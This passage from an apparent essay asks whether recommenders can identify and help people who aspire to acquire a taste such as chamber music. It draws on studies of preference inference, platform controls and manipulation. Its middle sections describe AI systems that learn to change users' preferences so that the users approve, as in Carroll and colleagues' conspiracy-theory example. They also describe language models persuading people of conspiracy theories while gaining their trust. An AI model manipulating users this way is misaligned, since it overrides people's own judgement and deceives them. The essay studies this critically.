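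Other experiments suggest that people lose motivation when AI does the work for them. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments in which 3,562 people did office tasks, such as drafting an email. Fortune (2025) reports that when participants moved on to a task without AI, their intrinsic motivation was 11% lower and their boredom 20% higher. In *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?* (Mei, Brewis and colleagues), 225 students wrote better stories and other creative pieces with AI but had a worse experience of writing them.

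The effect may extend to persistence. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading comprehension test in which researchers gave some people AI help and later removed it. These people solved 76% of the last three problems, compared with 89% for people who had never had help, and they skipped more. *Missing the point?* (2026), a post on a University of Edinburgh blog, uses MacIntyre's ideas to argue that a student who relies uncritically on AI may still get her degree but misses the training in judgement that the work was meant to give her. All this supports Callard's view that the work has to stay the student's own. It is less relevant to a system that asks the student questions and leaves her to answer them.

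Studies of teaching give more hopeful results. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined 133 studies. One category of outcomes covered interest, motivation, confidence, enjoyment and self-regulation, and AI improved it by 0.65 standard deviations on average. The improvement was 0.86 when the AI acted as a tutor and 0.50 when it was just a tool. But it was 1.04 in studies with at most 50 people and 0.47 in those with more than 100, so small studies may exaggerate the effect. The figures don't separate interest from the rest of the category, and only two of the 133 studies were about art or music.

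*Who Benefits, and When?* (2026) followed students' interest in mathematics over a semester on an AI learning platform. Their interest rose at first and then faded. The rise was mainly among students who started with at least moderate interest, while those who started with little showed no significant change. This is bad news for Bill, though Wolfson would probably have predicted it. The platform had game-like features and may not have offered much conversation, so a better tutor might do more for uninterested students.

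Most of the research on music is about making it. In *The influence of collaborative music creation supported by generative artificial intelligence*, Zhuang and Li (2026) studied 405 students in China and linked AI support for composing in groups with greater creative interest. The students also worked with one another, which MacIntyre would think important. *Empowerment or dependency?*, a review of AI in music education, describes students who composed with a program that handled the rules of counterpoint, so they could spend their effort on aesthetic choices. Their motivation increased. Composing this way might teach Bill more about how four parts fit together than another month of listening.

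None of these studies took people who were bored by an art, gave them months of conversation about it and then checked whether they still sought it out a year after the software was gone. A trial could do this with quartets by having one group discuss each piece with a chatbot, another discuss the same pieces in a class, and a third only listen. A year later, everyone could choose between a concert ticket and its price in cash.

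## Whether present signals can reveal an aspirant

A recommender can't usefully offer Bill a teacher or a path to quartets unless something in its data indicates that he wants one. Engineers mostly hope to infer this from users' behaviour. Brown thinks they have to ask users, and Callard's account suggests that even an honest answer will be incomplete.

### Two listeners with the same log

Suppose Walter uses the same app as Bill. Walter has no interest in chamber music, but he often plays a mixed playlist that his sister made, and he skips the quartets when they bore him. Bill plays the same playlist because it has quartets on it. After a month, their logs are identical down to the second. (Both men's histories and all the numbers about them in this section are illustrative.)

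| Type of track | Started | Finished | Average time played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartet movement (12 minutes) | 20 | 0 | 3 minutes |
| Pop song (3 minutes) | 200 | 190 | 2.9 minutes |

Any ranking that uses only logs gives each track a score of this form:

Score = f(this listener's log, all users' logs, the track)

Bill and Walter have the same log, so they get the same score for every track, whatever f is. A bigger model or more data about other people would change both men's scores by the same amount. If the system includes some randomness, Bill might get a quartet tonight when Walter gets a pop song, but only by chance.

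The system can at most estimate how many people with this log are aspirants. Suppose 60 of 1,000 such listeners are, and that recommending a quartet has a value of 5 for an aspirant and −1 for anyone else. The expected value of recommending a quartet is then 0.06 × 5 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.64, so the app should recommend pop to all 1,000, which is right for Walter but wrong for Bill. Quartets would be worth recommending only if more than one in six of these listeners were aspirants.

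Real logs are never identical. Bill might turn up the volume for the slow movements, or pause for a minute before he gives up. But an engineer still has to find out which differences between listeners matter. To learn that pausing is a mark of aspirants, a model needs examples of people already known to be aspirants, and logs don't come with that label, so somebody has to ask some listeners. The model could then look for the same pattern in people nobody has asked, much as companies already predict survey answers. The example of Bill and Walter therefore shows that logs aren't enough on their own, but they could still be useful when combined with other evidence.

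The same problem arises with Brown's user who stops on a video for twelve seconds. If he has just scrolled past video x and stopped at video y, Brown lists six descriptions that fit:

- He generally enjoys videos like y and wants more of them.
- The video caught his eye, but he has no preference between videos like x and videos like y.
- It caught his eye, but he thinks such videos are a waste of time and would rather have ones like x.
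- It caught his eye, but he thinks both kinds are a waste of time and would rather have a third kind, z.
- He didn't watch it at all, and stopped scrolling because his spouse was talking to him.
- He watched it because he hated it, and wants no more like it.

Under the first description, the system should show more videos like y, and under the last it should show none, although the twelve seconds are the same. None of the six fits Bill's three minutes of Haydn. He didn't enjoy the music and it didn't attract his attention, yet he wants more of it. We would have to add a seventh, of someone who was bored but wants to go on because he hopes to stop being bored. Brown's users already know which videos they would rather have, so a system could in principle serve them by finding out which ones. To serve Bill, it would also have to recognise that he wants something he doesn't yet like.

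### Adding signals one at a time

A listener who goes back to a quartet he abandoned a few days earlier may be trying to learn to appreciate it. The evidence is stronger if he searched for the piece, because most listeners who were simply bored by it would hear it again only when the playlist repeated. But someone who plays slow movements to fall asleep might also search for it, as might someone who wants to keep up with a music-loving boss at dinner. Listening records also miss aspirants who hear the piece again in a concert hall.

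A stated goal helps with some of these cases, because the man who wants to sleep has no reason to tell the app that he wants to love chamber music. The table adds the two signals to the example.

| Evidence | Aspirants | Others | Share who are aspirants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log alone | 60 | 940 | 6% |
| Also went back to an abandoned quartet | 36 | 94 | 28% |
| Also told the app they want to love chamber music | 18 | 6 | 75% |

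Going back to an abandoned quartet is enough to make quartets worth recommending, and the stated goal makes the case much stronger. But the last row leaves out 42 of the 60 aspirants, who either didn't go back to a quartet or never mentioned their goal. The six non-aspirants in that row might include the man with the musical boss and a few people who just like the idea of being cultured. Stating a goal is easy, and people often forget the goals they stated in January.

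A survey some weeks later could identify those who have lost interest by asking whether they want another quartet next week even if it bores them. Bill would say yes and Walter would say no, whereas both would rate their enjoyment of the last quartet 2 out of 7. However, Bill would say yes whether he was beginning to hear more in the music or was just being stubborn.

A written request can contain much more information than a ticked box, but Bill may ask for the wrong music. He might type "relaxing string quartets for the evening", because he associates quartets only with relaxation, and get an album meant for sleep. Or he might ask for Beethoven's late quartets, because he has read that they are the summit of the repertoire, and get the forty-minute Op. 131 on his first night. The first request could also come from somebody who wants background music, and the second from a lifelong quartet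 lover or somebody who wants to sound respectable.

An app can infer more from a user's request and listening log together than from either alone. If someone asks for late Beethoven but has never finished a quartet movement, he is probably not a lifelong lover of quartets, and the app could reasonably start him on something shorter and tell him why. It still can't distinguish an ambitious beginner from someone who only wants to seem cultured.

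The app could try to find out in a dialogue, by offering a list of twenty famous pieces with a sentence about each and asking whether that would be enough. The man with the boss would be delighted, but Bill would want to go on listening. The question adapts Callard's example of the leaked answer sheet, and it works because Bill can already judge whether a shortcut would miss the point.

A dialogue risks creating the desire it seems to discover. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) notes that economists who study how to get people to reveal their preferences usually assume those preferences are fixed. Interacting with a recommender may help shape them, a process psychologists call preference construction. Brown accepts that this happens between people too. He imagines that the lawyer who would rather paint became frustrated with her career only when a colleague asked whether she had always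 seen herself as a lawyer.

Suppose the app asks Walter whether he would like to grow into more demanding music, and he says yes because refusing seems rude. The system then records him as an aspirant, though he wasn't one a minute earlier. The question may have helped him, as the colleague's question helped the lawyer, but his answer is poor evidence of what he wanted before and may not be good evidence of what he wants now.

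### Whether recommenders measure what is good for people

The philosophers Donal Khosrowi and Lukas Beck raise a broader doubt, which applies to Walter as much as to Bill. In *Like It or Not* (2026), they question whether recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare, or how well people's lives go. Recommenders are commonly said to estimate users' preferences and use them to recommend good items. This claim justifies recommenders by their effect on welfare, and assumes that satisfying preferences is what makes a life go better. Khosrowi and Beck base their doubt on the research behind this claim, which they argue has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related and relies instead on outdated economic theories that decades of work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences have contradicted.

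Bill chooses pop but would prefer to be someone who chooses quartets, and nobody knows yet which would make his life go better. If an engineer describes all of this as estimating Bill's preferences, it is unclear whether the engineer is estimating what Bill chooses, what Bill would prefer to choose, or what would make Bill's life go better.

A measure can be useful if it rises and falls with the thing we care about, even if nobody can say exactly what that thing is. People used thermometers long before they had a good theory of heat. This reasoning is fair when the available measures agree, as thermometers roughly did, but clicks, enjoyment and considered judgements often disagree, as they did in the news experiment. Someone then has to say which measure tracks welfare, and more data of the same kinds won't settle that.

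Khosrowi and Beck are also concerned with self-fulfilling predictions. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue that such predictions create new responsibilities for the people who build and regulate the systems. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes how this works in recommenders. If a model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it. Predictions can also defeat themselves, as when a traffic service reports that a road is clear and drivers crowd onto it.

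The system predicts that Bill won't finish a quartet, so it recommends none, and he plays fewer. By the end of the year, his log contains even less chamber music, which seems to confirm the prediction. The same thing happens to Walter. The system was right about Walter and may have been wrong about Bill, but engineers who check its predictions against the logs will find no error in either case.

Samsun Knight, a researcher at the University of Toronto, has modelled what this could do to people's tastes over many years (Dolan, 2026, *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*). Like Stigler and Becker, Knight assumes that people learn to enjoy a style by hearing it. Knight also assumes that they tire of it if they hear too much. In one version of the model, the recommender treats engagement as a measure of quality and doesn't account for its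 own effect on what is familiar. When a simulated listener ignores an unfamiliar genre, the system scores the genre as bad and eventually stops trying anything new. A second version accounts for familiarity but plans only for the short term, and it also explores too little. Simulated listeners do better when the system makes moderate random errors, because some of those errors introduce them to a style they can learn to like.

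Knight thinks hip-hop might never have taken off if Spotify had been as dominant in the 1980s as it is now, since many rock listeners disliked it at first. That seems too strong, because people also heard hip-hop at parties and on their friends' stereos. In the model, the recommender controls everything a listener hears, but Bill also has his class and his symphony subscription. The model is a much better fit for someone who finds all her music through one app.

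Under the model, the app might be able to tell Bill and Walter apart without asking them anything, by playing each of them an occasional quartet. Over time, Bill might last four minutes, then six, while Walter would still skip after three, so their logs would no longer be identical. But this could easily take a year, and by then the months when Bill most needed help would be over.

### The controls that platforms offer

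Asking people about their aspirations would be quicker than inferring them from signals, if people were willing to answer. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2021) asked 120 American users of YouTube's mobile app to name three things that made them feel most in control of how they spent their time there, and three that made them feel least in control. Searching and playlists mostly gave people a sense of control, while recommendations and autoplay mostly took it away. Recommendations accounted for more than 70% of the time people spent watching YouTube.

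Lukoff and colleagues then held design sessions with 13 users. The users wanted more control when they had a specific intention, such as cooking a recipe, but preferred to let the app take over when they just wanted to relax. The study is five years old, and the survey participants were fairly heavy users, who watched for a median of 101 minutes a day. They also reported how much control they felt they had, which may differ from their actual control.

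Bill doesn't fit neatly into either group. On Tuesday evening he intends to listen to a quartet but doesn't know which one, and on Friday he just wants to relax with some pop. A permanent setting would be wrong on one of the two evenings.

Since then, large platforms have introduced more ambitious controls. In December 2025, Instagram launched a feature called Your Algorithm for its short videos. It lets users choose which topics interest them, based on their activity in the app (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). By June 2026, users could add or remove interests across the main feed, short videos and the Explore page (Ziyauddin, 2026, *Instagram Introduces 'Your Algorithm'*). But they couldn't use the feature to request more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Users asked for this option in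 the most popular comments on a post about the feature by Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri (Dmytro Syzov, 2026, Internetua).

Bill could add chamber music to his topics on Instagram, which would distinguish him from Walter. But the topic wouldn't show that he is a beginner, since a professional violist might add it too.

Spotify's Prompted Playlist lets a subscriber describe in whole sentences what she wants to hear, then builds a playlist that she can set to refresh daily or weekly. *Prompted Playlist in Beta Coming to Premium Listeners in More Markets*, published by Spotify, gives examples such as long electronic playlists without lyrics for a working day, or favourite songs that the listener hasn't played this year. Each song comes with a line explaining why it was included. Spotify began testing the feature in New Zealand on 11 December 2025 (*You're in Control*) and extended it to the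 United States and Canada in January 2026, on the 22nd according to PPC Land's *Spotify hands playlist control back to listeners with AI driven prompts* (2026).

Some descriptions of Spotify's Prompted Playlists come close to Bill's case. Android Central's *Spotify’s ‘Prompted Playlists’ lets you take more control of its algorithm* suggests that someone who wants to get into metalcore, a mixture of heavy metal and hardcore punk, could request a playlist that starts there and then offers unfamiliar music. In The AI Economy's *Prompted Playlist Is Spotify’s Bet on More Intentional Music Discovery*, someone speaking for the feature promises that users "don't need to know the right words, categories, or genres".

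Two details are less helpful to Bill. Spotify says that each playlist takes account of a listener's entire history since she joined, so his years of listening to pop might skew the selection towards quartets that sound like pop. And if a listener shares her prompted playlist with a friend, the system adapts it to the friend's taste. If a woman who loves quartets sent Bill the playlist she wished she had started with, he would get a version adjusted to the taste he is trying to change.

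Spotify's editable taste profile shows listeners how the company understands their taste. Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026) reported in September that eligible Premium subscribers could use it to describe what they want to hear next.

We don't know how many people use any of these tools. Spotify's announcements describe what some listeners have requested, but not how many have done so. Stray and colleagues found that many users of older controls "simply don't see the value in engaging with them", and they list how to make controls that people will use as an unsolved problem. They also cite evidence that people can be more satisfied with a placebo control, which does nothing, and can fail to notice even large effects of a real one. Bill would be especially easy to fool because he can't yet tell a well-chosen quartet from a badly chosen one.

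Brown replies that this evidence is about buttons such as "see fewer posts like this", and that people may respond differently to a recommender they can talk to, which is possible. Mosseri said he wants Your Algorithm to become central to Instagram instead of a simple setting, and the company has tested buttons under each short video that let users say whether they want more like it. Such changes should produce more feedback, but mostly quick reactions to single items, which are the least likely to reveal an aspirant.

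Another option that Brown discusses would require less of Bill. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has proposed "middleware", which would let users replace a platform's ranking with one from an outside organisation, such as a group of universities. A conservatoire could offer a feed for people new to chamber music. Bill doesn't know enough to choose the pieces himself, but he could probably choose the conservatoire. By choosing its beginners' feed, he would also tell the app a lot about himself.

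### Whether control prevents discovery

Giving users more control over recommendations could make it harder for them to develop new interests. Brown worries that Ellie House might never have questioned her sexuality if her apps had always asked what she wanted before suggesting anything.

Brown bases his remedy on his view that House learned something because a system had grouped her with other people and she noticed the grouping. He considers controls a threat only if they remove or hide such groupings. If a user asks for ten random cooking articles from the *New York Times* every day, the system can provide them without comparing her with anyone. But it could also tell her that she often reads what a certain group reads and ask whether she wants more of it, or offer to describe the other people who like the same articles.

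A version of this could work well for Bill. The app might tell him that he gives up on most quartets after three minutes, that some people who now play them every week once did the same, and that it can show him what those people played next. He would probably accept. Walter would get the same message and decline, losing only a few seconds. The exchange would give both Bill and the app information that isn't in his listening history.

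Brown admits that the tension remains, and there are two further difficulties. One is that a system may have no honest description to give. Brown notes that the categories in these models needn't correspond to any group that people would recognise, and that "users like you" is uninformative unless the user knows how those users resemble her. The lines that accompany each song on Spotify are a start, but they give a reason for choosing the song without describing whom the system has compared the listener with.

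The other difficulty is that House and Bill are looking for different things. The recommendations prompted House to recognise something that, by her account, was already true of her. Bill can't find a love of quartets by studying his recommendations, since he doesn't have one yet. But an unrequested recommendation can give someone like him the first wish to acquire it. Perhaps Bill's project began with ten seconds of a slow movement in a film. Once he has the wish, control is mostly useful to him. It could most disadvantage people who have never thought of asking for quartets but would have been glad to come across one. A simple compromise is to leave a few places in every playlist outside the listener's control, which would also provide the occasional surprises that helped Knight's simulated listeners.

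### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Researchers could test directly whether any of these signals identify aspirants. They might recruit 5,000 listeners who finish pop songs and abandon quartets. If 6% are aspirants, the group would include about 300.

For a year, half of the listeners, chosen at random, would get regular recommendations of quartets, and the rest would get their usual recommendations. Without random assignment, the app's own predictions would determine who heard quartets. The researchers would also interview half of each group about their musical goals at the start. If many more of the interviewed listeners than of the others took up chamber music, being interviewed would have helped create the wish that the interviews were meant to record.

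The hardest part would be deciding who had really been an aspirant. Experienced music teachers could interview everyone at the end of the year, without seeing the logs or the earlier answers. They would ask what each person had tried, what they had given up for it and which shortcuts they had turned down, and would check the answers where possible against concert tickets and class registers. Counting the people who ended up loving quartets would be inaccurate, because some aspirants fail and some people come to love music they never set out to love. Two teachers should judge each case separately, because people can misremember their own motives.

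The researchers could then train several models on some of the interviewed listeners and test how well each picked out the teachers' aspirants among the others. One model would use only the logs from the first month, and the rest would add returns to abandoned pieces, stated goals, written requests and the opening interviews. If the first model did as well as the last, Brown would be wrong that recommenders need to ask. If the interviews helped a great deal, a company that relied on logs could not justify calling its listeners' wishes unknowable. If no model did much better than guessing, the most sensible policy would be to offer everyone a quartet now and then, explain why, and make it easy to refuse.

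## When a changed taste is the user's own

Suppose an app does recognise that Bill wants to love chamber music, and two years later he loves it. He may have achieved this with the app's help, or the app may have done it to him. Callard would count only the first as aspiration, but Bill's listening history could look the same either way. Three invented cases help to distinguish the two possibilities.

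Guided Bill gets what he asked for. The app tells him it will lead him from film music to Beethoven's late quartets, gives a reason for each piece and lets him change course.

Steered Bill has no wish to love quartets and hasn't asked for anything. A record company with a large chamber music catalogue pays the app's maker to find it new listeners. The app plays him the same pieces in the same order as guided Bill, but without explanation and mostly late in the evening, when he is usually too tired to skip. He ends up loving quartets just as much.

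Leon uses a video app and has no interest in gambling. He happens to watch clips of slot machine wins for longer than other clips, so the app recommends more of them. A year later he watches them for two hours a night, bets every weekend and says the app introduced him to the best part of his week.

The table lists six tests of whether a change is someone's own, with the answers that seem right for each man.

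| Test | Question | Guided Bill | Steered Bill | Leon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Did he want the change before it began? | Yes | No | No |
| Approval afterwards | Is he glad of it now? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Would he reconsider if he learned something relevant? | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Openness | Did he know what the app was doing, and for whom? | Yes | No | No |
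| Freedom to stop | Could he have slowed, stopped or redirected the process? | Yes | Only by luck | Less and less |
| Real worth | Is the thing he now values worth valuing? | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

### Asking the earlier self

Asking whether the user approved of the change beforehand separates guided Bill from the other two, as most people would expect. But this is too strict as a general test, because people often come to love things they never asked for. Children, for instance, don't ask to love reading before anyone reads to them. The test is also too lenient, because if a pill could make Bill love quartets overnight, he could ask for it and still pass without doing any of the work.

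An earlier wish can also be a poor guide to what should happen later. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet, he hates it. An assistant that followed his original wish would keep encouraging him anyway. Similarly, an app that held Bill to his first request would keep playing him quartets after he had honestly concluded that they weren't for him.

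Following a user's earlier preferences can also prevent a change that the user would have welcomed. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, initially approves of. If he starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even though he would eventually have questioned them.

### How a system can produce its own approval

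Testing whether the user approves of a changed taste afterwards allows for lucky discoveries, but Leon passes this test as easily as guided Bill does. Carroll and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain the problem.

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and a reward function R scores the result. The system looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how he evaluates what happens, such as his preferences, beliefs and emotions. They call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. An action can now change the person as well as the world, so the model needs the probability of each combination of the two:

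Pr(next s and next θ, given the current s, the current θ and a)

Each θ has its own reward function, so a person may score the same event differently before and after he changes. The engineer has to decide which scores to add up. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options, including these three:

Initial reward = sum over all steps of the score by θ at the start

Real-time reward = sum over all steps of the score by θ at that step

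Final reward = sum over all steps of the score by θ at the end

In their main example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first scores a step with conspiracy theories at −100 and a step without them at 10. Seeing them turns him into a believer, and his scores become 100 and −100. Over three steps, the totals are:

| Whose scores count | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories every time |
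|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob at the end | 30 | 300 |

Leaving Bob alone is the best choice only if his original scores are used. If his final scores are used instead, the system does best by turning him into someone who will approve, and his earlier objections no longer count. Leon's gratitude is like that 300, because the app produced it by changing him.

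Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time come closest to using real-time scores. Such a system would leave Bob alone if it planned only two steps ahead, because converting him would total 0 and doing nothing 20. If it planned three or more steps ahead, converting him would score higher. They also prove a general result for systems that can change a person permanently. If the average score per step is higher after the change than the best the system could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by changing the person. Planning only one step ahead doesn't fully solve the problem, because clickbait gets its click immediately and the user loses trust later.

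People may even approve more of an influence that misled them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued for the theory with some people and against it with others. Those who heard the case for it rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI. A later correction reversed the effect on their beliefs, which suggests we should ask for people's approval only after telling them what happened.

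If steered Bill learned about the record company, he might still love quartets but resent how he came to love them. Approving of a taste is different from approving of how it was acquired. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent approval of how a taste was acquired only indirectly, because its reward functions don't score changes from one cognitive state to another.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, which allows only policies that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no system. This would protect Bob and probably Leon. But it would also stop the app from helping Bill, who on the earlier scores currently rates a life with quartets at 2 and a life without them at 8. Carroll and colleagues admit that in many settings doing nothing may be the only policy that passes.

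A cleverer formula wouldn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, Diana doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's, but many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would not want a recommender to convert Bob. We therefore can't tell help from harm by the scores alone, and have to consider how the change came about or what the person came to value.

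### Reasons and hidden influence

Guided Bill loves the way the viola takes over the tune, and he would lose interest in a performance that blurred it. Leon keeps watching after a friend adds up what he has lost, and he can't say much about the clips except that the wins are exciting. Steered Bill is harder to classify. He hears everything in a quartet that guided Bill hears, so his love is just as responsive to the music. But the change began because a company paid for it and he was too tired to skip, not because of what he now hears. Responsiveness to reasons is therefore better evidence of how well someone now grasps a value than of who led him to it.

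In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) are more concerned with whether people know that someone is influencing them. They define manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's ability to choose, with arguments or incentives that he can refuse. Coercion leaves him only one acceptable option, but he knows what is happening. A manipulated person doesn't know about the influence, so he can't take it into account when he decides.

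Susser and colleagues give the example of a man who loves martinis but ought not to drink. If friends parade the finest martinis in front of him and he gives in, they have tempted him but not manipulated him, because he could see what they were doing. If other friends, knowing he worries about his weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he decides not to drink, they have manipulated him, even though he agrees that he shouldn't drink. The app has done much the same to steered Bill, by manipulating him into something good.

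It's unclear how much the app would have to disclose to avoid this. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar point about graphic health warnings on cigarette packets, which don't explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that smokers can guess roughly why the warnings are there. The influence would be hidden if that guess were wrong, for instance if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking. By this standard, guided Bill has to be right about where the path leads and who chose it, but he doesn't have to understand the ranking formula.

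Leon's case is less clear, because Susser and colleagues think manipulation requires someone to intend the influence to be hidden. Perhaps nobody at the video company intended anything about gambling. Its engineers trained a system to increase viewing time, and the system exploited a weakness that none of them knew Leon had. Susser and colleagues also describe a broader category of manipulative practices, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. This could cover a company that ought to have known what it was doing to people like Leon.

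But openness alone wouldn't make the taste Leon's own. If the app told him that it was recommending gambling clips because he found them hard to resist, Susser and colleagues would no longer call this manipulation, just as they deny that blatant guilt trips are manipulative. They would say either that Leon couldn't resist, so the app had coerced him, or that he could have resisted and acted on bad reasons. His love of slot machines wouldn't be much of an achievement in either case.

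Disclosure changes how people respond, at least in politics. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment on 60 British policy issues. Telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, while a label had only a small effect. A discreet "sponsored" tag might therefore do little for steered Bill. Guided Bill wants the app to influence him, so he may not mind being told that it is doing so.

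### Freedom to stop

In *The Value Change Problem*, the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. For Ammann, a change's legitimacy depends on how it comes about, not on whether the new value is good. It depends mainly on how far the person determines the process, including whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

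Ammann imagines three people who all come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for several weeks until he begins to appreciate the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender shows Finley a stream of videos about its joys. Within weeks Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about jazz. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. Finley's is unclear. Nobody applied the kind of pressure the cult used, but Finley was fairly passive and the company's commercial interests shaped the recommendations.

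Steered Bill is in a similar position to Finley, but somewhat worse, because his app was carrying out a plan for him in particular. He could skip any piece, but he couldn't call off a plan he didn't know existed, and would have escaped it only if he had happened to skip enough pieces. Leon could easily have closed his app on the first evening, but he finds it much harder after a year. A company could measure this difficulty by checking how many of the users who try to cut down succeed.

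A reader of Ammann's posts objected that a change can be acceptable even if nobody can stop it halfway, just as it may be sensible to cross a hanging bridge where stopping is dangerous. Bill might sign up for a month-long course and hand his phone to a friend because he expects to want to quit. He would have made his free choice at the start. Ammann sees the appeal of such cases but would rather miss some good changes than give up legitimacy as a standard and risk much worse ones.

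Ammann's other requirement, that systems should not prevent legitimate change, applies to ordinary recommenders. An app that leaves quartets off Bill's list because he would probably skip them may prevent such a change.

### Whether anyone can aspire to what is worthless

Ammann deliberately leaves out the question of whether jazz is worth loving. Callard thinks the worth of a thing matters to whether someone aspired to it. In *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, she argues that aspiration is a kind of learning, and that nobody can learn what isn't there. If being a gangster has no value, nobody can aspire to be one. A person can still have the ambition to be a gangster, because on Callard's account ambitious people can make large changes in the world without learning why they are making them.

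Callard therefore holds that we are responsible for our good values to the extent that we reached them by aspiring. We can't aspire to bad values, so we are responsible for those to the extent that they result from a culpable failure to aspire. Guided Bill deserves credit for loving quartets, while steered Bill deserves little. Leon deserves some blame if he neglected chances to develop better interests, but probably less if he had few when the app reached him.

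Suppose that Leon had asked to love slot machines, and that the app had helped him openly and let him stop whenever he liked. He would have approved beforehand and afterwards, and might have worked as hard as guided Bill. Callard would still have to deny that he had aspired. This is the least intuitive part of her view, because a gangster who trained for ten years seems more responsible for what he has become than one who drifted into crime. Callard could reply that the gangster who trained is more culpable because he had ten years in which to notice that something was wrong. This correctly holds him more responsible, but it blames him only for failing to notice, and most people would also blame him for the training.

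The worth of a thing is also hard to judge. Leon might say he has learned to enjoy suspense, and he might be partly right, though the money he loses is easy to count. Brown mentions the philosopher Charles Taylor's proposal that an authentic person's desires have to relate to publicly shared values, which would rule out a life spent counting blades of grass. Shared values would at least give an engineer a standard to consult, but in hip-hop's early years they might have discouraged a curious rock listener from trying it.

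Openness and freedom to stop seem to be mostly tests of whether the app treated someone acceptably. To decide whether he achieved something, we also need to know what he did himself and whether the result was worth having. Both can be matters of degree. Susser and colleagues quote Joseph Raz, who called an autonomous person "part author of his own life", and Brown thinks that other people's recommendations help to make us who we are. Before her brash son decides to become an oncologist, a mother may help him by asking how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month. The decision is still his, because he can think about her question and disagree.

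Steered Bill could still become part author of his taste late in the process. If he found out about the record company, asked himself whether he still wanted quartets in his life, and then took a class to understand them better, his later progress would be his own, though the first two years would still be something the app did to him.

### How much software changes what people want

All this would matter less if software had little effect on what people want. Most of the direct evidence on AI persuasion concerns political opinions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then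 had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This is reassuring about covert persuasion in politics, but we can't infer much from it about steered Bill. The chatbot had to wait for the policy to come up, whereas a music app chooses something every few minutes. The chatbot also had to argue against a view that people already held. Bill had no opinion about late Beethoven, and a taste may form through repeated exposure without any argument.

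The larger effects of open persuasion may not last either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that when they contacted participants again in September 2026, AI's effect on their policy views had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. In a related experiment on donations to charity, neither AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision made roughly four and a half months later. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that AI's persuasive power in studies hasn't carried over to the real world.

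Outside politics, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 233 people making financial decisions, such as what to buy, and emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. They concluded in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* that AI can manipulate such decisions. But someone may buy a thing under pressure without coming to value it. The closest evidence about taste is still Liang and Willemsen's six-week study, in which people's most-played tracks moved slightly toward a genre they had chosen themselves. None of these studies shows whether a recommender can give people a lasting love of something they never asked for.

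### A test that would separate help from steering

A long experiment could find out. Researchers might recruit 4,000 adults who don't enjoy chamber music, some of whom would like to. Everyone would agree in advance to changes in their recommendations that the researchers would explain only at the end of the first year. The researchers would then divide them at random into four equal groups:

- Open guidance toward quartets, with a reason for each piece and a button to stop.
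- The same pieces in the same order, without any explanation.
- Dull background music for strings, also without any explanation.
- Their usual recommendations.

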